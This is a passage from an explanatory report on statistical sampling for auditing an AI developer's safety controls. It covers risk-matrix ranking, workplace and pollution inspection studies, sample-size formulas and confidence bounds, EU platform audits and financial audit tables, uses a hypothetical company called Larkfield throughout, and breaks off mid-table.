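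Residual ranking is better when someone independent has recently tested the controls, or when the board wants to know where to spend money on new ones. Gap ranking is better when the risks' owners supplied the residual scores and nobody has checked them. This is probably usual at AI developers, since Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve safety frameworks they examined zero for internal audit involvement. A third option is to rank by inherent score. This ignores the company's claims about its controls, and would put entries 9 and 17 first without pushing entry 33 to the bottom.

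The order of real AI risks also changes when assessors take controls into account. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate each risk again, assuming that companies and governments adopt pragmatic mitigations. Under business as usual, the experts gave competitive dynamics, the risk that a race between developers leads to unsafe systems, a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, that estimate was no longer above 10 percent, while those for the risks of environmental harm and of unemployment and inequality still were. These ratings are only loosely comparable to those in a risk register, because business as usual already includes today's controls.

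### When a risk matrix does worse than chance

Even if staff judge every control correctly, the grid can still rank risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, who published the best-known critique of risk matrices in 2008. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably get the top rating for frequency. The one-ounce spill counts as negligible in severity, so its overall rating is medium, while the ten-pound spill is rated high. Yet the leak rated medium releases 840 ounces a week, or about 52 pounds, roughly five times as much fuel as the other.

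A ranking with some errors of this kind can still be better than a coin toss, but Cox showed that it can be worse when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that severe risks tend to be rare and frequent ones mild. Vatanpour and colleagues explain the proof, which uses a grid with two levels of frequency and two of severity. A risk is rated low if both are low, and medium if exactly one is high. In the proof, frequency equals a constant minus severity.

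Suppose each risk's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and the grid counts anything above 0.5 as high. A risk with a severity of 0.40 and a frequency of 0.35 has a true size of 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.14, and the grid rates it low. A risk with a severity of 0.10 and a frequency of 0.65 has a true size of only 0.065, but the grid rates it medium. Every low-rated risk is larger than every medium-rated one, because the low-rated risks all lie between 0.125 and 0.141 and the medium-rated ones all lie below 0.125. An auditor who tests medium risks before low ones would therefore choose the smaller risk every time, while a coin toss would choose the larger one half the time.

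In a passage reproduced by Wolters Kluwer, Cox grants that matrices can be very useful when likelihood and severity are positively correlated. Vatanpour and colleagues expect the correlation to be negative in many practical cases, because risk management has made the most serious hazards rarer. A negative correlation is more likely with residual scores, because a company usually puts its strongest controls on its most severe risks, and those controls often lower the likelihood without changing the severity, as with entry 9.

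Multiplying ratings from 1 to 5 doesn't solve the problem, because the ratings are ranks, not amounts. On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues used, "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, while "catastrophic", two levels up, means more than a million deaths. Suppose each level on Larkfield's scales represents ten times as much as the one below. A risk with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a risk with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. The second risk is ten times as likely but a hundredth as severe, so it has a tenth of the expected harm despite its higher score. On scales like these, the auditors should add the levels instead of multiplying them. The first risk then scores 6 and the second 5, which is the right order.

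Untested controls also matter more when each level is a tenfold change. Larkfield claims that its controls lower the likelihood of theft by four levels, or a factor of 10,000. Even a 1 percent chance that they don't work at all would raise the expected harm to about 100 times what the residual score implies.

The practical evidence shows less misranking than the theory suggests. In the blood transfusion data, Vatanpour and colleagues found a strong negative correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity, yet their matrix put the larger observed risks in the higher category. It misordered risks only when they added four artificial data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They conclude that Cox's concern is valid but had limited practical effect in this case, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. Their matrix used tenfold steps, and they tested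 it on only twelve infections. It also put risks that differed by a factor of 1,000 into the same "low" category.

### How reliable AI risk scores are

All of these calculations depend on staff choosing the right levels, but the frameworks give them little guidance. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. The thresholds often use words like "severe" without measurable conditions.

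Experts can disagree widely even when they share a detailed rating guide. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the factors they rated, on a scale where 1 is perfect, well below the usual minimum of 0.40. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, the most dangerous topics. Some raters were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. If two people at Larkfield differed by that much on the likelihood of a risk with severity 5, their scores would be about 8 points apart. This evidence is indirect, because rating a chatbot's replies is a different task from rating a company's risks.

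*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers a task closer to what a risk owner does. Experts estimated how much AI would help criminals carry out ransomware attacks. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. Severity ratings may therefore be less reliable than likelihood ratings, and multiplying the two carries any error in severity into the risk score.

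Past incidents provide firmer numbers but are a poor guide to new dangers. *CORTEX* (2025), a scoring method for AI systems in use, bases likelihood on how often a type of incident appears in a public database, so emerging risks may get only 1 or 2 out of 5. Severity starts at 4 for every risk. Before later adjustments, an emerging risk therefore scores 4 or 8 and a frequently reported one scores 20, even if the emerging risk has few recorded incidents only because the AI capability behind it is a few months old.

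Averaging many opinions helps, but it doesn't settle the order of the top risks. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, 272 people over three rounds gave dangerous capabilities an average 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. That overlaps with the interval for competitive dynamics, which ran from 12.0 to 21.6. A company's register may contain the opinion of only one risk owner, so Larkfield's auditors should not treat the entry in tenth place as clearly more dangerous than the one in fifteenth.

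### Workplace inspections in the United States

Targeting records by risk score can work better than choosing them at random, even when the scores are unreliable and give only a rough ranking. The best evidence on this comes from government inspections, where researchers can count what happened afterwards.

From 1999 to 2014, an OSHA programme selected workplaces for inspection by their past injury rates. For most of that time, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries. About 3,500 with the highest rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. The average rate on the primary list was 12.8 injuries per 100 full-time workers, compared with 2.3 across the private sector. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software chose workplaces from it at random. The random draw let researchers compare workplaces chosen for inspection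 with equally dangerous ones that were not.

Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used 16,141 such cases from 2001 to 2010 and found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a drop of 9 percent. Arnold Ventures, a funder of the research, gives a smaller figure in its summary, *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. In the analysis specified in advance, inspected workplaces had 4 percent fewer serious injuries, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). That estimate did not adjust for OSHA's inspections of 24 percent of the comparison group in the next three years, which helps explain the difference. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

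The experiment compared inspected and uninspected workplaces within the high-risk lists, so it did not test targeting against random selection from all workplaces. An earlier study by the same group found that random inspections in California reduced injury rates by 9.4 percent. If the percentage is similar everywhere, inspecting workplaces with more injuries prevents more of them than inspecting workplaces chosen at random.

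Johnson and colleagues also simulated other rankings and found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a statistical model predicted the largest reduction. Choosing those with the highest predicted number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. Ranking by past injury rates was therefore useful but far from the best method. An auditor might likewise improve on a company's scores by adding other information, such as recent staff changes or a control's history of failures.

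The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) notes that inspectors who relied on injury rates visited many firms that complied fully with the rules, and missed firms that reported their injuries inaccurately or whose dangerous conditions had not yet caused serious harm. Johnson and colleagues found no sign that workplaces had adjusted their reports to stay just below the cut-off. But missing hazards that have not yet hurt anyone is a serious problem for AI auditors, because most catastrophic risks in a register are of that kind.

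### Inspectors' discretion in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat, India, compares targeted and random inspections more directly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes work with the state's pollution regulator, whose inspectors normally decide which plants to visit. The sample consisted of 960 high-polluting plants, according to J-PAL's summary of the project, which has the same title. The researchers assigned 481 plants at random to receive extra inspections, so the regulator could not choose which plants got them, and left 479 as a comparison group. Each plant in the first group got one extra visit early in the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter.

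The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance improved only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose. When inspectors could choose which plants to visit, they visited half of them less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it depends on assumptions about how the regulator and the plants behave.

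The regulator achieved this even though it had poor information about the plants' pollution, which supports the claim that a rough ranking is enough. However, the Indian inspectors judged each plant themselves, while Larkfield's auditors would start from scores that Larkfield wrote. The auditors could reduce this difference by rescoring the most severe risks themselves before choosing what to test.

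Both studies measure how much harm inspections prevent, but not how accurately the inspected sites represent the others. An auditor needs to know this before saying anything about the entries left out.

### Ten clean entries out of 80

If the auditors test the ten entries with the highest residual scores and all ten pass, they have established that these ten describe their controls accurately. As with the 30 most severe incident files, the result does not extend to the rest, so the deviation rate for the whole register could be anywhere from 0 to 87.5 percent.

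Finding the top residual risks in order doesn't show that the rest are, because some of the lower entries owe their low scores to a control. At Larkfield, the ten highest residual scores run from 15 down to 9, so the theft of model weights, which scores 5, is among the 70 entries the auditors didn't test. If its controls don't work, its true score is 25, higher than that of any entry they tested.

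Ten clean entries chosen by inherent score would support a stronger statement. Suppose the ten highest inherent scores, which are rated before controls, run from 25 down to 15. None of the other 70 entries would then exceed 15, even if all their controls failed. This limit holds only if Larkfield's staff rated the inherent risks correctly, and it applies to each entry separately. Scores from a risk matrix cannot be added up, as Vatanpour and colleagues note, citing the international standard on risk assessment, so the limit does not apply to the harm that the 70 risks could cause together.

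## Random selection and what a clean sample shows

Suppose Larkfield's auditors had instead drawn ten register entries at random, and all ten had passed. They could then state with 95 percent confidence that no more than 19 of the 80 entries, or 24 percent, would fail the test. When they tested the ten entries with the highest residual scores, the failure rate across the register could have been as high as 87.5 percent. A limit of 24 percent is still loose, but it covers the whole register and depends on how the auditors draw the entries rather than on Larkfield's risk scores.

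### Simple random, systematic and stratified selection

Simple random selection gives every item, and every combination of items, the same chance of being chosen. To draw 59 of the 600 incident files this way, the auditors fix the list, number the files from 1 to 600 and use a random number generator to pick 59 different numbers. They keep the list and the seed, the starting value from which the generator computes its numbers, so that a reviewer can repeat the draw. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025), a study of online platform audits, contrasts this with convenience sampling, in which a researcher takes whatever is easiest to reach. Reading the files that a manager has already printed would be convenience sampling.

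In systematic selection, the auditor takes items at a fixed interval from a random starting point. To sample 60 of the 600 files, the auditor uses an interval of 10. The generator picks a number from 1 to 10, and the auditor takes that file and every tenth one after it. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the standard on audit sampling, requires the auditor to make sure the interval doesn't match a pattern in the list.

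For example, Larkfield's staff are supposed to check an access log every day, but nobody does it on Sundays. An auditor who tests every seventh day of a 52-week year gets 52 days that all fall on the same weekday. Six of the seven possible starting days give a clean sample, even though one check in seven is missing. A simple random sample of 52 days would miss every Sunday only about once in 6,000 draws. Each day has a one-in-seven chance of selection under either method, but the formulas below also require every combination of days to be possible.

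In stratified selection, the auditor divides the population into groups and draws a separate random sample from each, so every group is sure to appear in the sample. Bodkin and colleagues suggest it for audits of research teams, so that auditors can follow trends across the organisation. Under the Irish standard, the auditor may project each group's result only to that group and must then combine the projections.

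Suppose 60 of Larkfield's incidents were severe and 540 were minor. The auditors draw 20 severe files and find 4 deviations, then draw 40 minor files and find 2. They project 12 deviations among all the severe files and 27 among all the minor ones, for a total of 39 in 600, or 6.5 percent. Dividing the 6 deviations by the 60 files tested would give 10 percent, which is too high because severe files make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the population.

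### Haphazard picking

An auditor who picks items haphazardly tries to imitate a random draw without using a random number generator. The statisticians Deming and Arkin warned in the 1950s that such samples might be biased, and some experts later advised auditors to compensate by testing up to twice as many items. Hall, Herron and colleagues tested that advice in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*. They had 142 people pick items from two simulated populations, one of goods in inventory bins and one of payment vouchers. The participants were final-year accounting students, according to the researchers' summary in the Journal of Accountancy, *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001). An item's size and location affected whether the students picked it, and larger samples had much the same composition as smaller ones.

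Larkfield's auditors would pick from a list on a screen, not from bins. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three later experiments on lists, which also found several differences between haphazard and random samples. The researchers had expected people to save effort, deliberately spread out their choices and react to how an entry looks.

A larger sample doesn't correct selection bias. Suppose 120 of the 600 incident files are long and 20 percent of them are defective, while 2.5 percent of the 480 short ones are. That makes 36 defective files, or 6 percent of the total. If an auditor is half as likely to pick a long file as a short one, the expected share of defective files in the sample is 4.4 percent. Doubling the sample makes the auditor more confident in an estimate that is still too low. The bias would be harmless if long and short files were defective equally often, but the auditor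 cannot know in advance whether they are.

Professional auditors still pick samples haphazardly. Britain's audit regulator, the FRC, studied the sampling methods of seven large firms for its *Thematic review* (2023). In several audits, the team had recorded its method as "Random" but had picked haphazardly. The regulator notes that haphazard picking was most useful when companies couldn't supply their records electronically. Larkfield can export its files in a minute, so its auditors have little reason to pick haphazardly.

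Auditors who ask an AI model to choose 59 files at random may get a haphazard sample too. In *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, Coronado-Blázquez (2025) asked six models for a random number 75,600 times in total and found that they favoured certain numbers predictably, much as people do. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven newer models, with their reasoning switched off, to choose at random between equivalent options. In the worst case, a model chose one option 97 percent of the time, when an even draw would have given 25 percent.

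Letting the model run code only partly solves the problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports strong biases even when Gemini models called a standard random number function, possibly because the tool set the seed itself. Gemini 3 Pro became much more reliable when the researchers told it to use the current time as the seed. The latest models may do better, but the auditors can avoid the problem by running the generator themselves.

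### The chance of finding a deviation

Let *f* be the deviation rate in the population and *n* the number of items in the sample. A single random draw gives a sound item with probability 1 − *f*. If the population is large, removing a few items hardly changes the rate, so all *n* items are sound with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of at least one deviation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of a large set of files are defective, a random sample of 59 has a 95.2 percent chance of including at least one defective file, because the chance that all 59 are clean is 0.95^59, or 4.8 percent. A sample of ten has only a 40 percent chance of including one.

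Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to plan audits of whether researchers understand the work that AI has done for them. If researchers fail 25 percent of such audits, 17 audits per quarter give a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. They assume that failures are independent, meaning that one team's failure doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption matters when auditors draw conclusions about a continuing stream of work, but not when they take a simple random sample from a fixed list. Even if all of Larkfield's defective files came from one team in one bad week, the chance of drawing at least one would depend only on how many there are.

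### The upper bound after a clean sample

Before the test, the auditors know *n* and calculate the chance of finding a deviation for an assumed *f*. After a clean sample they have to reason in the other direction and ask which deviation rates would make such a result unlikely. Let *c* be the confidence level, such as 0.95. The upper bound *U* is the rate at which a clean sample would have a probability of exactly 1 − *c*:

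(1 − *U*)^*n* = 1 − *c*, so *U* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

For 59 clean files at 95 percent confidence, *U* is 1 − 0.05^(1/59), or 4.95 percent. For 40 clean files, it is 7.2 percent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives the usual shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the bound at roughly 3 divided by *n* at 95 percent confidence. For 59 files this gives 5.1 percent, which is close enough for planning.

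Auditors usually start from the tolerable rate and look for the smallest clean sample whose upper bound doesn't exceed it.

| Tolerable rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

Lowering the tolerable rate from 5 to 1 percent takes about five times as many items, while raising the confidence level from 90 to 95 percent takes only about 30 percent more. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to false alarms by a detector of AI-written text. To show with 95 percent confidence that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand human-written documents, a tester would need to run it on 2,995 of them without a false alarm.

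The table works only if every sampled item passes, and a sample from a good process will often include a defective one. If 6 of Larkfield's 600 files are defective, the rate is 1 percent, well below a tolerable rate of 5 percent. A random sample of 59 files would still have a 46 percent chance of including at least one defective file. The auditors could not then confirm the 5 percent limit from that sample, even though Larkfield meets it.

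The bound also gets looser when auditors test several requirements at once. Suppose they check 20 requirements in each of the 59 files and find no deviations. For 95 percent confidence that all 20 limits hold together, they replace the shortcut 3/*n* with ln(20/0.05)/*n*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives a limit of about 10 percent for each requirement, twice the limit when testing only one.

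### What 95 percent confidence means

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over many samples. If auditors repeatedly drew random samples of the same size and calculated the upper bound each time, at least 95 percent of the bounds would be at or above the true deviation rate, whatever that rate is. The figure does not mean that 95 percent of the files are sound, or that there is a 95 percent probability that Larkfield's own rate is below 5 percent.

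Auditors make the second mistake too. According to the FRC, they interpret a test at a 95 percent confidence level to mean a 95 percent probability that the balance is free of material error. That probability also depends on how common material errors are to begin with.

Suppose auditors test 59 files at each of 1,000 large developers. Of these, 900 are weak, with defects in 5 percent of their files, and 100 are sound, with no defects. About 44 of the weak developers will have a clean sample by luck, and all 100 sound ones will have one too, so about 30 percent of the 144 developers with clean samples are weak. If instead 100 developers were weak and 900 sound, the confidence level would still be 95 percent, but only about 5 of the 905 clean samples, or 0.5 percent, would come from weak developers.

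The auditors also have to fix the sample size before they see any results. A planned sample of 93 files with one deviation supports the same 5 percent limit as 59 clean files. But adding 34 files only after one of the first 59 fails gives the auditors a second chance to confirm the limit. If the true rate is 5 percent, this raises the probability of wrongly confirming it from 4.8 to 7.5 percent.

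*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) gives election auditors a way to decide during sampling whether to continue. They draw ballots one at a time and recalculate the limits after each. The probability that all of these limits are correct at once is at least 95 percent, so officials can stop as soon as the limits confirm the winner, or continue to a full recount. Larkfield's auditors could use the same method on incident files, but at any given sample size the limits are usually wider than those from a sample fixed in advance.

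The confidence level covers only sampling risk, not misread files, missing files or changes in the process after the last file on the list.

### Small and large populations

The formulas above are inaccurate for Larkfield's 30 release records because each record the auditors test noticeably changes what is left. Suppose 3 of the 30 are defective and the auditors test 19. They find no deviation only if all three defective records are among the 11 they left out, which has a probability of

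11/30 × 10/29 × 9/28 = 4.1 percent

So 19 records give a 95.9 percent chance of finding at least one of the three. With 18 the chance would be 94.6 percent, just short of 95. In general, if *D* of *N* items are defective, the exact probability that a random sample of *n* is clean is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The top line counts the samples that contain only sound items, and the bottom line counts all possible samples.

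If only 2 of the 30 records were defective, the auditors would need to test 23 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one were defective, they would need to test 29, which saves one day of work compared with testing all 30. Even the 19-record plan saves only 11 days and leaves more than a third of the year's releases unread, so testing all 30 is usually sensible. IAASA also notes that sampling small populations may be less efficient than other ways of getting the evidence.

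When a population is large, its size has almost no effect on how many items the auditors need to sample. The next table shows the sample sizes that give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one deviation when 5 percent of the items have one.

| Items in the population | Defective items | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 38 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 600 | 30 | 56 |
| 6,000 | 300 | 59 |
| 600,000 | 30,000 | 59 |

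The first file drawn has a 5 percent chance of being defective whether the list has 60 files or 600,000. The size of the list matters only if the auditors test a large share of it, because each sound file they remove raises the proportion of defective ones among the rest. A developer with ten times as many incidents as Larkfield therefore needs a sample of almost the same size, and "we tested 10 percent of the files" is a poor measure of how strong the evidence is. A 10 percent sample of 60 files, which is 6 files, would miss all three defective ones 72 percent of the time.

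### Detecting, bounding and estimating

The sample size auditors need also depends on what they want to show. If Larkfield claims that its committee approves every release before deployment, the auditors can disprove the claim with one late approval, such as the one in record 12, and don't need to know how many others there are.

To bound the rate, the auditors need enough clean items to show that it is unlikely to exceed a limit. This gives them an upper limit on the rate, not an estimate of it. After 59 clean files, the true rate could be 4 percent or zero, and the auditors cannot tell which from the sample. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in tests of AI models. When the researchers saw no harmful output in their samples, the exact method for calculating the limits gave a lower limit of zero.

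Estimating the defect rate to within a margin on either side takes many more files. If 6 of 59 random files are defective, the best estimate is about 10 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 21 percent. If the auditors expected a rate of 10 percent and wanted to know it to within 5 percentage points, they would need to sample about 113 of the 600 files. For a margin of 3 points, they would need about 235.

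An auditor who confuses a bound with an estimate can make a clean sample look much stronger than it is. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that two common ways of calculating a margin of error give an interval from zero to zero if the sample contains no deviations. An auditor using either one would report a rate of exactly zero after 59 clean files, or even after 5. The exact method avoids this, but auditors should say whether they are reporting a ceiling or a two-sided interval. At 95 percent confidence, the ceiling for 59 clean files is 4.95 percent, while the top of the two-sided interval is 6.1 percent because the method splits the allowed error between the two ends.

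### The one disastrous file

The main objection to random sampling is that it can easily miss the item that matters most. Suppose one of Larkfield's 600 incident files describes an intruder who copied part of the model weights, and staff closed the file without finding out how the intruder got in. A random sample of 59 files has a 9.8 percent chance (59 in 600) of including that one. To raise the chance to 95 percent, the auditors would have to test 570 files. If Larkfield had 6,000 incidents, a sample of 59 would support nearly the same bound on the deviation rate, but its chance of including that file would fall to about 1 percent.

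The usual reply is that the sample is meant to measure how well the process works, not to find a single case. If staff closed the file on the intruder too early because they often close files too early, other files will have the same fault. If 60 of the 600 files have it, a sample of 59 has a 99.9 percent chance of including at least one. The auditors can then report that Larkfield doesn't investigate incidents properly, and fixing that would also prevent future disasters.

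This answer works when serious failures have ordinary causes, but not when the disastrous file is the only one of its kind, perhaps because Larkfield has never had another intruder of that skill. One defective file in 600 is a deviation rate of 0.17 percent, which would satisfy any tolerable rate in the first table. A late signature and an unexplained theft of weights also count as one deviation each. When one item in a population can account for most of the harm, the auditors therefore need to look for it directly as well as draw a random sample.

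An auditor who read every file Larkfield labelled severe would find the intruder if staff had labelled the incident correctly. If staff had filed it as a minor login problem, the auditor would miss it, but the random sample would still have a 9.8 percent chance of including it.

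## Sample sizes auditors use and what they support

To show that no more than 5 percent of Larkfield's incident files are defective, the auditors would need to check about 56 and find none defective, and they have only 40 days for all three kinds of record. Auditors in other fields are also short of time, and many test fewer than 56 items, often following a fixed rule such as taking 25 items from any large population. The formula for the upper bound shows how strong a claim each rule supports.

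### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. These audits are a useful guide for auditing AI because they mostly test procedures, such as the handling of illegal content, rather than sums of money. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for sampling. Auditors must choose the sample size and method without interference from the company, and must minimise detection risk, which is the risk of missing an error or omission that matters to the company's compliance. The sample must be representative, which can mean allowing for changes to the service during the year, personalised algorithms and groups such as minors. The audit report must justify the sample size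 and method.

The regulation sets no minimum sample size. Auditors must state a materiality threshold, the level of deviations beyond which their conclusions would change. They may express it in words instead of numbers. The preamble suggests that auditors could sample from each of the groups that personalisation creates, or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable.

A small random sample can miss a whole part of a service. If a platform's moderation failed completely in one of 24 equally common languages, a random sample of 25 decisions would include none in that language about 35 percent of the time. Stratified selection, with at least one decision from each language, would avoid this.

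Sekwenz and colleagues compared how the audit firms applied these rules in the first reports, from 2024. EY, which audited Apple, Google, Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and Snapchat, described its method in the most detail. It used attribute sampling, in which each item either passes or fails. In an example from its reports, the sample is 25 items for populations of more than 250, and 10 percent of the items, with a minimum of five, for smaller populations.

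KPMG, which audited TikTok, AliExpress and Amazon, mostly drew random samples and tested more items for higher-risk controls. Deloitte, which audited LinkedIn, Booking.com, Microsoft Bing and Zalando, used both statistical and non-statistical sampling and set tolerable error rates and sample sizes partly by judgement.

Deloitte's and EY's reports left out many details. Deloitte's mentioned mathematical models for sample size without naming them, and did not indicate when the auditors had chosen not to use statistical sampling. EY's did not explain which attributes the auditors had checked or which risks these related to. Readers can't tell what a clean result means without such details, and omitting them is hard to reconcile with the duty to justify the sample. The firms may have changed their methods since these first reports.

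### What a clean sample of 25 shows

If auditors find no faults in a random sample of 25 from a large population, they can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is at most 11.3 percent. For a platform that made 10 million moderation decisions in a year, that rate would allow up to 1.13 million faulty decisions.

EY's report on Snapchat gives a materiality threshold of 95 percent and an error margin of 5 percent. If this means that up to 5 percent of items may fail, a sample of 25 with no failures is too small to show that Snapchat met the limit. A process that fails 5 percent of the time would produce such a sample 28 percent of the time, so the sample gives only 72 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 5 percent.

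KPMG's report on AliExpress appears to apply a 5 percent limit to exceptions in the sample, which is much easier to meet than a 5 percent limit on exceptions in the population. One exception in a sample of 25 is 4 percent, but the rate in the population could be as high as 17.6 percent.

EY's rule for small populations supports even weaker conclusions. The next table applies the rule to populations of different sizes and shows the largest number of deviations each population could contain, at 95 percent confidence, if the sample has none.

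| Items in the population | Items tested | Most deviations possible |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 12 (40%) |
| 80 | 8 | 23 (29%) |
| 100 | 10 | 24 (24%) |
| 200 | 20 | 26 (13%) |
| 600 | 25 | 66 (11%) |
| 10 million | 25 | 1.13 million (11.3%) |

The first row matches Larkfield's 30 release records. If 12 of them were defective, the chance of drawing five sound ones would be

18/30 × 17/29 × 16/28 × 15/27 × 14/26 = 6.0 percent

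That is above 5 percent, so the auditors cannot exclude 12 defective records. After five days' work, they could state only that Larkfield released at least 18 of its 30 models properly. A rule that sets the sample size as a percentage of the population gives the least information for small populations, where testing every record would take the least work.

### Adding items after a deviation

When EY found an exception in a sample of 25, it tested at least 15 more items, for a total of at least 40. If auditors accept the process when the extra 15 have no exceptions, they appear to lose no certainty, because one exception in a planned sample of 40 gives the same upper bound as none in 25, 11.3 percent.

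But the company gets a second chance to pass, as in the earlier example of 59 files extended to 93. If 11.3 percent of its items have deviations, the first 25 sampled are all clean 5.0 percent of the time. Another 2.6 percent of the time, the first 25 contain one deviation and the next 15 are clean. The company therefore passes 7.6 percent of the time in total, not 5 percent. Auditors who reach one deviation in 40 this way should report a limit of 12.7 percent.

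They could avoid the problem by planning for the extension. If they start with 30 items and add 13 after a single deviation, a company with a deviation rate of 11.3 percent passes just under 5 percent of the time. This requires only three more items in the worst case, for a total of 43.

Financial auditors disagree about whether to extend a sample. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed sampling experts at six large accounting firms in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*. Two said their auditors could double the sample and accept the control if they found no more deviations. Doubling from 25 to 50 items is safer than EY's extension, since the same company would pass 5.8 percent of the time. Another expert said the firm usually did not extend samples because its auditors would probably find more deviations.

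GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), published jointly with the federal inspectors general, also advises against extending a sample unless the auditor planned for it. Auditors who want to add items should first consult a sampling specialist, and they may not use the manual's ordinary tables to evaluate the larger sample, because those tables apply only to sample sizes fixed in advance.

### The AICPA and GAO tables

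Most sample-size rules in financial auditing go back to a guide by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Of the seven large firms whose sampling methods the FRC reviewed, six based their sample sizes for controls at least partly on this guide, and the seventh didn't use a statistical model.

To find a sample size in the guide's tables, the auditor chooses a confidence level, a tolerable deviation rate and an expected number of deviations. Most firms that gave figures to Christensen and colleagues used 90 to 95 percent confidence, expected no deviations and set a tolerable rate of 5 to 10 percent. These choices give samples ranging from 22 items, at 90 percent confidence and a 10 percent tolerable rate, to 59 items, at 95 percent confidence and a 5 percent tolerable rate. One firm used confidence levels as low as 60 percent in some audits.

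These figures probably explain the sample sizes in the platform audits. For a tolerable rate of 10 percent at 90 percent confidence, auditors need 22 items with no deviations, or 38 with one. EY's 25 and 40 are slightly higher, and two of the firms in the FRC's review also went from 25 to 40 when they planned for one deviation. A 10 percent tolerable rate may be reasonable for one of several checks on an invoice, but it is high for the only committee that can stop the release of a dangerous model.

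The guide also has tables for evaluating a sample that contains deviations, including one reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*. "Overreliance" means trusting a control that fails too often, and a 5 percent risk of it corresponds to 95 percent confidence. For a sample of 150 items, the upper bound on the deviation rate is 2.0 percent with no deviations, 4.2 percent with two and 5.1 percent with three. An auditor can therefore find two deviations in 150 items and still support a limit of 5 percent.

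GAO's table for controls that operate more often than weekly uses 90 percent confidence. The first three columns below come from the manual. The last two give the chance that a company would pass the 5 percent test if its true deviation rate were 1 or 2 percent.

| Items tested | Deviations allowed for a 5% limit | Deviations allowed for a 10% limit | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% |
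|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 | 64% | 40% |
| 78 | 1 | 4 | 82% | 54% |
| 105 | 2 | 6 | 91% | 65% |
| 132 | 3 | 8 | 96% | 73% |
| 158 | 4 | 10 | 98% | 79% |

The samples in every row support about the same conclusion about the population. The larger samples mainly protect the company, because they make a good process less likely to fail the test through one unlucky draw.

GAO's 10 percent column has a narrow use. Auditors of financial reporting who expected a control to be strong but found one deviation in 45 items may lower their assessment of it and do more testing elsewhere. GAO does not allow this for controls meant to ensure compliance with laws and contracts, and treats such a control as not effective if it finds one deviation in 45. Larkfield's release approvals resemble a compliance control because their purpose is to make staff follow the safety framework.

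The table assumes a population of more than 5,000 items. For Larkfield's 600 incident files, the auditors would need a clean sample of 44 instead of 45.

### Controls that run daily, weekly or monthly

Many controls operate too rarely for a sample of 45, so auditors use much smaller samples that depend on how often the control runs. The AICPA suggests testing two occurrences of a quarterly control, two to four of a monthly one and five to nine of a weekly one. The FRC found similar minimum sizes at the seven firms. In a comment on AuditAssistant's *What is an appropriate way to select a sample for compliance testing?*, a former auditor gives customary ranges of 20 to 40 for daily controls and 25 to 60 for controls that run several times a day.

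| How often the control runs | Times a year | Usual sample | Most failures possible after a clean sample (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 | 2 | 2 (50%) |
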